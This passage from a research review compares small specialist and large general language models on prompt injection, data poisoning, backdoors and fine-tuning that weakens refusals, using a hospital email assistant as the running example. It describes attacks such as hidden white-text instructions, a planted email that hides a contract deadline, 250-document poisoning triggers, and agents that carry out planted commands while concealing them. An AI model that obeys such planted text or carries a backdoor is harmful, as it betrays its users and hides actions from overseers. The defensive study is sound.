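| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | None reported | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | None reported | 27.0 | 27.5 |

The three LLaVA models were much smaller than the other two. They also had an easier test, with 30 possible answers instead of 1,000, so only the gains from reasoning are comparable. Reasoning produced a statistically clear improvement only in the two models with adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues argue that a model has to understand an altered input reasonably well before it can reason about it, and that training on similar inputs provides that understanding.

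### Which protections can a small specialist have?

A hospital can give its spam filter adversarial training, which requires less computing because the filter is small. The narrow task also makes the training easier to set up, because an advertisement with a strange string at the end is still spam. For a general chatbot, even human experts may disagree about whether an answer to a harmful request counts as a failure.

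Small models can also reason, although the classifiers in Howe and colleagues' experiments gave only a label and so had no intermediate text to extend. Reasoning makes the filter more expensive to run, because the model might write thousands of tokens about each email. The hospital could save money by using a reasoning model only on messages that a first filter flags as suspicious, but an email that fooled the first filter would never reach the second. Reasoning is likely to help most when the hospital can state a clear rule, such as "never approve a change of bank details from an email alone".

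A small specialist lacks the benefits of a larger model, such as needing fewer attack examples and sometimes resisting attacks better when attackers change their methods. A frontier developer can combine those benefits with adversarial training and long reasoning. None of these experiments compared a frontier generalist with a small specialist trained against attacks on the same task, so they don't show which would make the better spam filter for the hospital. The hospital could find out by attacking both with the same new emails and allowing the same number of attempts on each.

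## Which models resist instructions hidden in the documents they read?

An attacker who fools an assistant that reads and acts on email can use the assistant's access to the mailbox, whereas fooling a spam filter only gets one email past it. Models differ widely in how well they resist such attacks, and the developer's training seems to matter more than the model's size or general ability. A narrow model can resist well if it never learned to follow instructions in general, but then it can't work as an assistant.

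### How a planted instruction works

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message is a conference newsletter whose last line, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction for any AI program to end its summary with the word "cabbage". The doctor can't see the line, but the assistant receives the text without the colours, so its summary may well end with "cabbage".

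*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful version. A user asks an assistant for any urgent emails, but a fake marketing message contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why models follow hidden instructions. The application joins its own instructions and the emails into one piece of text, and developers have trained the model to follow instructions in its input. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with an interface that accepts the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent interface. An application can put markers around each email, but the markers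 are also text, and the model has learned how much weight to give them only from examples.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, argue that developers can't simply patch a model's vulnerability to hidden instructions like a bug, because it comes from the same ability to follow ordinary language that makes the model useful. Whether an instruction is legitimate also depends on context. If a doctor tells an AI assistant to do whatever the head of department's email asks, the assistant should follow the instructions in that email.

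Developers can train a model to prioritise the trusted part of its input. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues do this by using a fixed format to separate the application's instructions from the data. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that StruQ and two similar methods remained vulnerable to known attacks, and were more vulnerable to attacks adapted to the defence.

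### Does capability help the attacker or the defender?

A planted instruction works only if the model can understand it and carry it out. A more capable model might therefore be easier to hijack, but it might also be better at recognizing that it shouldn't follow instructions in a newsletter when managing a doctor's mailbox.

Early experiments gave some support to the first idea. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) reports tests from 2022 that tried to make models abandon a task and print an attacker's phrase. The attacks succeeded 7.85% of the time against GPT-2 and 24.28% against Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. The researchers concluded that a model has to be "smart enough" to be hijacked.

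Sandoval and colleagues' other results don't rise or fall steadily with model size. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time against Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, 31% against Babbage and 18% against Curie. They write that Davinci appeared four times as vulnerable as Ada, but by their figures Ada was slightly more vulnerable than Davinci. GPT-2 had about four times as many parameters as Ada and was much harder to hijack.

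*Inverse Scaling* (2023) used a simpler test in which models had to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Beyond a certain size, larger models did worse because they started to follow the planted instructions. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of eleven tasks where larger models did worse, still larger ones improved again, although this result isn't specific to prompt injection.

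Larger models also often did worse at translation when the text contained a planted instruction, according to *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024). One worked example in the prompt prevented this in Llama 2, and some instruction-trained models improved with size. So training a model to follow instructions doesn't always help the attacker, and it may also teach the model which instruction to follow.

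### Thirteen frontier models under attack

Dziemian and colleagues tested newer models in a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, a participant controlled one piece of text that the model would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. The participant could see the conversation so far and knew exactly what action they had to make the model take. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

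Every model failed at least sometimes. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, compared with 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones resisted attacks better, as the second idea predicts. But the organizers switched off reasoning for Opus and Sonnet and left it on for Haiku, so the three weren't tested under quite the same conditions.

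Across developers, a model's capability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers concluded that the model family and its training matter more than capability.

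They then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of them, while Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, failed against 53%. The attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus. A hospital that tests a model only with attacks collected from weaker models may therefore overestimate the model's security.

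Even a rate of 0.5% can matter if an attacker is persistent. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

At 8.5%, an attacker would pass that level within 12 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the participants knew more about their targets than most attackers would. But many were inexperienced, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

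In the reruns, reasoning seemed to help one model, Kimi K2. Attacks on it worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. Bazinska and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader test of 34 models, for which they collected 194,331 attacks through an online game. Models that reasoned better tended to be more secure, but size did not correlate with security.

The models in the competition are no longer the latest. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 did very well on the separate benchmark described at the start, so developers can evidently make a frontier generalist quite resistant to hidden instructions. However, the competition included no small specialists for comparison.

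### Instructions on real web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested small models in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, using planted instructions they had found on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 instructions aimed at AI systems. Many came from site owners trying to disrupt programs that copy their content. Others were meant to promote a product or a job candidate.

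The researchers chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's complete response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. This table combines the results from all four.

| Models | Followed the planted instruction | Produced no usable answer | Warned about the instruction |
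|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, 8 to 70 billion | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70 billion or more | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed, size unpublished | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Small models did worst, especially on plain text, where they followed 8.0% of the hidden instructions, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. But the small group had only three models, and the 8.0% is 24 of 300 responses. The large models did slightly worse overall than the medium ones, which included a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

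Models also followed the instruction more often in plain text than in HTML (3.9% of responses across all models, compared with 1.1%). Most of the instructions were in parts of the page that visitors never see, such as comments or hidden elements. Converting the page to plain text removes the markup that shows this, as it did with the white letters in the newsletter. A hospital that converts emails to plain text to fit them into a small model's limited input may be making the attack easier.

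In six cases, the model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Most of the site owners used a few standard phrases and hadn't tested them against any particular model. The models also only had to write a summary, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with access to a mailbox.

### Agents with longer tasks

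*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had more power to do harm. Nineteen models worked on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a program or organizing files, and could run any command inside an isolated environment. The researchers hid instructions, such as to copy out a password or create an administrator account, in file names, settings, program output and other material the models would encounter.

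Another language model judged whether each attack had influenced what the agent did. The table shows ten of the nineteen models, with the share of ordinary tasks each completed without an attack.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 22.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 10.4% | 65.0% |
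| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Not published | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | Not published | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not published | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not published | 8.4% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | Not published | 41.9% | 92.5% |

Neither size nor capability gave consistent protection. The larger Llama model resisted attacks better than the smaller one, but among the Qwen models the smallest, which was also from a newer generation, did best. Attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-5 as against the less capable GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out along with the user's work, which fits the idea that a more capable model can be more useful to an attacker.

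GPT-5.4 completed as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5, and attacks on it succeeded about half as often. The gap was smaller under a second measure, in which software checked for traces such as changed files or stolen data. By that measure, 19.6% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 25.8% against GPT-5. The judging model tended to miss successful attacks that human reviewers caught, so small differences in the table mean little.

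The results also depend on the software a model works through. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, with the same models and tasks, only 22% succeeded again.

Warning models not to follow planted instructions also helped. On a selection of attacks and tasks where models had been especially vulnerable, the warning reduced average attack success across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, attack success fell to 1.4%. A hospital can add such a warning to a small model at almost no cost, but it should check the effect on ordinary work, because the warning lowered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's task completion rate by 16.9 percentage points.

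### A model that knows only one task

A specialist has its best chance if its owner removes the general ability to follow instructions, or never adds it. Piet and colleagues tried this with Jatmo. A newly pretrained language model, called a base model, mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers normally turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many different instructions and suitable answers. Jatmo skips that stage:

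1. The developer collects ordinary inputs for one task, such as customer reviews that need a summary.
2. An existing assistant model receives the task instruction with each input and writes the answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the inputs and answers, without the instruction.

An ordinary application gives a general model both an instruction and the document. With Jatmo, the specialist model receives only the document. It has been trained to treat everything it receives as material for its one task, so it should summarize a sentence addressed to an AI program like any other. The assistant in Jatmo's second step is still vulnerable to planted instructions, so the developer has to keep them out of the training documents.

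Piet and colleagues built specialist models for seven tasks, including translation, summarizing news and detecting abusive comments. With 400 or fewer training examples each, the specialists came within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality. The most effective attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the specialists. An attack counted as a success only if the model printed the attacker's word and nothing else. When the researchers read the outputs for one task, they found four partial successes among 3,900 attempts.

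This protection comes from the narrow training, so a large base model could have it too. Small size helps indirectly, because a single task often doesn't need a large model.

This method is less flexible because a hospital would need a separate model for each task, such as summarizing referrals or sorting messages. None of these models could respond to a doctor's new request, so the method can't produce the email assistant. It also doesn't protect against other manipulated inputs. For example, a message's wording could still lead the sorting model to mark it urgent, even if the model doesn't follow the instructions inside it.

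### Why the specialist can still fail

Jatmo assumes that a base model fine-tuned for one task won't understand other instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that this often isn't true. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a single task, such as writing poems from titles, and then gave it unrelated requests. An automated judge compared its answers with those of a version with ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

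The untuned base model won 2.4% of the comparisons. After training only on poems, it won 22.9%, and after training only on school mathematics, 23.7%. The poetry model could write recipes and biographies when asked. Training on chess games didn't help, and that model won only 2.1%. Pretraining apparently teaches a model a good deal about how answers relate to requests, and a little fine-tuning on ordinary prose can get the model to use it.

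These experiments make Jatmo's protection less certain for a model that writes summaries or letters. A model that produces only codes or labels may be safer, since its training looks less like answering a request. The experiments didn't hide instructions in documents, so they don't show that an attacker could hijack the poetry model.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested Jatmo against stronger attacks. They trained three small base models to summarize reviews of beauty products, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same examples for comparison. They used software to generate many variations of two attacks, one to make the model add a word to the end of the summary and the other to make it give the current date. They measured summary quality by overlap with reference summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

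| Model | Instruction tuning before the task | Summary quality | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | No | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | No | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | No | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes | 0.88 | 100% |

The three specialists were much harder to hijack than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but attacks sometimes succeeded when they mixed languages or resembled a request for code. The specialists also tended to follow commands such as "append" or "ignore", which Suri and McCrae attribute to the tutorials and programming discussions in the pretraining data.

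For most buyers of small models, the last row may be the most important. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same narrow fine-tuning as the others, but every attack still worked on it. A hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary chat model on its own task therefore shouldn't expect Jatmo's protection, which requires starting from a base model.

The better summarizers were easier to hijack. Suri and McCrae see a trade-off between quality and security, but four models are too few to establish one. The quality comparison also favored GPT-3.5-Turbo, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries.

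### Resistance or incompetence?

The smallest Qwen model in that experiment had the lowest attack success and the worst summaries. Perhaps it ignored the planted instructions because of its training, or perhaps it was simply bad at following text of any kind. An attack success rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because it combines two probabilities:

attack success = chance that the model tries to follow the instruction × chance that it manages to

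Suppose a small model tries to follow 40% of planted instructions and succeeds at 30% of those, for an attack success rate of 12%. A larger model tries to follow only 20% but succeeds at 95% of those, for a rate of 19%. The small model looks safer, although it tries to follow twice as many planted instructions. An attacker could exploit this by asking for something easier, such as leaving one email out of a summary.

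Several of the low rates in these studies have causes of this kind. In the web study, models followed 0.2% of instructions when they received the server's complete response, but 25.8% of those runs produced no usable answer because the text was too long for some of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 3.2%, but they warn against reading this as resistance because a spending limit had cut off its runs. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and counted an empty reply as "non-vulnerable", though it also analysed such replies separately.

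Low capability doesn't reliably protect a model from hidden instructions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama in the INFUSE experiment completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, yet 29.9% of attacks on it succeeded. Many of the planted actions were probably easier than the users' tasks, since running one harmful command takes less skill than repairing a program.

Before testing an assistant with a planted instruction, a hospital could openly ask it to perform the action that the instruction will request. If the assistant can't do that, its failure to do so during an attack is no evidence of security. The hospital should also record whether the assistant finishes the doctor's own task, with and without the planted instruction, because an attacker who can't take control of the assistant may still be able to stop it from doing its job. In the INFUSE experiment, attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded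 only 8.4% of the time, but the share of users' tasks that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

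## Does specialization reduce the ways a model can be attacked?

Specialization can prevent some kinds of attack, but mostly when the model's owner also narrows its training data and permissions, which owners of large models can do too. Specializing a model through fine-tuning can also create a weakness, because it often makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A language model's attack surface depends on what the model can do, what it can access, what data it was trained on, and how many parts the system has.

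### What the model can do

An attacker can't talk a model into supplying knowledge it never acquired, so one defense is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or a filtered version.

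To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the main training collection. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

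The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the removed subject. They had to drop many questions from the standard test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. On a version where the model couldn't compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their knowledge of unrelated subjects didn't noticeably suffer.

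The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, while attackers could typically undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text.

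But filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with a particular scientific abstract. Both the filtered and the unfiltered models did well when given the abstract, so a filtered model with a web search tool might look up the information that was removed from its training data. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

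This protection comes from the choice of data, and it may be stronger in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/30 of the computing power. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead lowered that fraction to about 1/7,000. Both methods worked better in larger models.

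How long the protection lasts depends on what the attacker wants. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. Learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers may be enough to pass this test, which could explain why filtering held up so much better in the biology experiments.

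Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder by adding one update after every 50 ordinary pretraining updates that trained the model to predict medical text worse. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For a model with 113 million parameters, the method only tripled the number of tokens needed.

Most small specialists don't have this kind of protection. A fine-tuned Llama model, for example, still has whatever it learned from the web. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that general models have learned from so much data that nobody can test for every harmful capability. Giving such a model a narrow job hides most of those capabilities from its ordinary users, but an attacker may still find them.

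Even a model trained on a narrow field from the start may have learned knowledge that can be misused. BioMedLM was trained on biomedical papers, the kind of text most likely to contain what O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove. A model specialized in contract law would probably know less about dangerous biology, but it might be better at helping someone write a fraudulent contract.

### What the system can reach

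Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each person and program should have only the access their job requires. An assistant that summarizes a doctor's email needs to read that doctor's inbox, but it doesn't need to send messages, open other people's inboxes or connect to outside websites. If its account can't send email, a planted instruction to forward the inbox will fail even if the model tries to follow it.

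The software around the model has to enforce these limits. If the prompt merely tells the model never to forward email, an attacker may get the model to ignore that instruction.

Permissions can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose attackers can hijack a small model in 4% of attempts and a large one in 1%, but the small model can read one inbox and the large one can read 1,000. The average attempt then exposes 0.04 inboxes through the small model and 10 through the large one. If the large model could also read only one inbox, the average attempt on it would expose 0.01 inboxes, a quarter as many as through the small model.

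A narrow task makes it easier to decide which permissions a model needs. A hospital program that sorts referrals by urgency needs access to one folder and a way to attach a label. The hospital can't predict every request a general assistant will receive, but it can grant access for one request at a time and withdraw it afterwards, rather than giving the assistant access to everything in advance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for dangerous knowledge, in which a provider connects its model to a restricted database only when a trusted user is asking.

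*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) shows why a hospital shouldn't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. Nakao and Takemoto put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each 270 harmful instructions, such as to show a patient's health records on the room's television. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of their responses. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Among open-weight models, larger and newer ones tended to be safer.

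Every model, from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, controlled the robot through the same 11 skills. If the robot's software couldn't open health records, none of the models could have displayed them. But the robot needs some dangerous skills. A robot that can hand out medication can give it to the wrong patient, so the hospital might require a nurse to approve each dose.

Least privilege also can't prevent harm from the access that remains, such as an urgent email left out of a summary.

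### What the model learned from

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

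Researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make the finished model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

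The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares the smallest and largest models. The last row shows how many documents an attacker would have needed under the old assumption of 0.1%.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
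| Documents needed at 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

Training on more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger model. A larger collection also gives attackers more places to plant documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of one well-known training collection. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

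The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later safety training, so their experiments don't show that an attacker could keep a backdoor working in a finished commercial model. In one test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The behaviours they tested were simple, and more complicated ones might require more poisoned examples.

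A specialist trained on private records, such as a hospital's, is harder to poison because strangers can't easily add documents to them. Outsiders can still add some text through referral letters and emails, and any contractor the hospital hires to write or label training examples could be working for an attacker. A small dataset doesn't much reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, so the hospital benefits mainly from controlling who can contribute data. Its staff could also read a few thousand examples, which nobody can do with 260 billion tokens.

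However, the hospital controls only the last stage of training, and a backdoor in the original model can survive that stage. If the hospital downloads a ready-made medical model, it also has to trust whoever fine-tuned that model. This may be a company with a reputation to protect or a stranger who has published little about the training data.

Ordinary safety tests may not reveal a backdoor in such a download. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary refusals and 100 harmful answers to harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the researchers added the three words, the rate rose to 63.3%.

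A hospital choosing between a large company's hosted model and a medical model from an unknown developer therefore can't assume that the medical model is cleaner. The company's model learned from far more public text, but the company has more money to filter that text and more to lose from a scandal. The hospital can reduce the uncertainty by fine-tuning a well-known developer's base model on records the hospital has checked.

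### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if nobody has tampered with the data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. One pass over the first collection raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The second collection also made both models less safe. Adding 500 refusal examples to the first collection reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not reduce it further.

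Later experiments with medical, legal and financial data mostly found losses too, but the losses varied a lot in size. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models and gave each one 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that each model did not refuse, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Medical | Legal | Financial |
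|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion parameters | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama already refused almost nothing, so its refusal rate could barely fall. The other two models became less likely to refuse in every case shown, though most changes were small. The requests were also undisguised, and an answer that wasn't a refusal might still have been useless.

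How researchers count refusals can also distort the results. Paramkusham first reported that legal fine-tuning had raised the share of requests Llama didn't refuse to 70.2%. But the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals in which the model used a curly one, as it often did. Correcting this reduced the share to 10.2%.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses in safety when models were pressured over several messages in Japanese. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 5.60, and a medical model fine-tuned from it scored 4.50. With 32 billion parameters, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. The larger medical model lost more safety through fine-tuning but was still slightly safer than the smaller one.

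Medical fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. In the robot experiment, Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant overall safety benefit. Some medical models were less safe than their general counterparts, while one family was safer.

Refusing harmful requests is only one kind of safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a medically fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model did worse on every safety measure, including how it handled contradictory information. When the researchers changed a patient's demographic details, the fine-tuned model gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases and the original did so in 6 of 40, a difference that could be due to chance.

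Specialist training may lead a model to give a professional answer to every question, even an unethical one. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested models in finance, medicine and law, and found that legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's question and suggested a strategy. Several legal and financial models had the lowest safety scores in the comparison.

### Can an owner keep the refusals?

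An owner can add examples of good behaviour to the fine-tuning data, but has to choose them carefully. When Paramkusham mixed in answers from a popular dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, the refusal rates of Gemma and Llama fell by about 10 percentage points on average and 45 in the worst case. Most of the added answers were helpful replies to ordinary questions, so they probably taught the models to comply. Examples that show refusals might work better.

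Another approach is to repair the model after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing some of the model's weights directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Shifting the model's numbers in the direction of this difference, r, makes the model more likely to refuse.

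The team took r from the original model and adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights so that an affected layer's output, h, becomes

h′ = h + α × (r · Πh) × r

Here Π keeps only the part of h that harmful prompts typically produce, the dot product r · Πh measures how strongly that part points toward refusal, and α scales the correction. For a harmless prompt, r · Πh should be close to zero, so the output hardly changes.

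The researchers tested this on five publicly available specialists based on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests in their own field, and how often a gradient search for a hostile string succeeded.

| Specialist | Unsafe answers, before repair | Unsafe answers, after | Gradient search, before | Gradient search, after |
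|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama 2, legal | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama 2, financial | 8.5% | 7.1% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, financial | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |

The repair increased refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.3 percentage points. The financial Gemma model improved most but lost up to 5 points on tests of general ability. The results don't include the original models' scores, so they can't show how much of the problem fine-tuning caused. Chhabra and colleagues expect that attackers who adapt to the repair could get around it.

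This repair requires access to the weights, so a hospital can repair its own open-weight model of any size, but not a model it rents.

An owner can also protect refusals during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions substantially weakened refusals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A method that limits changes to the internal patterns behind refusal preserved more refusals, but medical performance was slightly lower.

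Whichever method the hospital uses, one test of one fine-tuned model isn't enough. When Paramkusham trained the financial Gemma model three times with the added examples, changing only the random starting point, the three versions failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests, and trying the different settings users can choose.

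How much weakened safety training matters depends on who can send the model text. A model that extracts medication lists from a hospital's own notes may never receive a harmful request, while a chatbot for patients will. The hospital can avoid the problem by prompting a generalist model with written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, because prompting leaves the weights, and the developer's safety training, unchanged.

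### Ten specialists or one generalist?

If the hospital used a separate specialist for each of ten tasks instead of one generalist for all of them, an attacker would have more targets, but each successful attack should do less damage.

Say that an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a serious weakness in any one model. If the ten specialists fail independently, the chance that at least one has such a weakness is

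1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 40%

If a hospital uses ten specialized models, one per task, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero. With one generalist, the chance of any failure is only 5%, but that failure affects all ten tasks. The average number of affected tasks is 0.5 in both cases. The hospital may prefer frequent small failures to rare large ones if it can keep working while one model is out of service.

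But the specialists probably won't fail independently. If the hospital fine-tuned all ten from the same Llama model, a backdoor in that model or a successful attack on it could affect all ten. In the extreme case, the hospital would have the generalist's 5% chance of losing everything and still have ten models to maintain. Using base models from several developers would reduce this risk but create more work.

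Specialized models can also pass attacks to each other. Suppose one model summarizes a referral and another uses the summary to book an appointment. If an instruction planted in the referral makes it into the summary, the second model may treat it as trusted. The hospital should check what the models pass to each other, even if each did well in its own tests.

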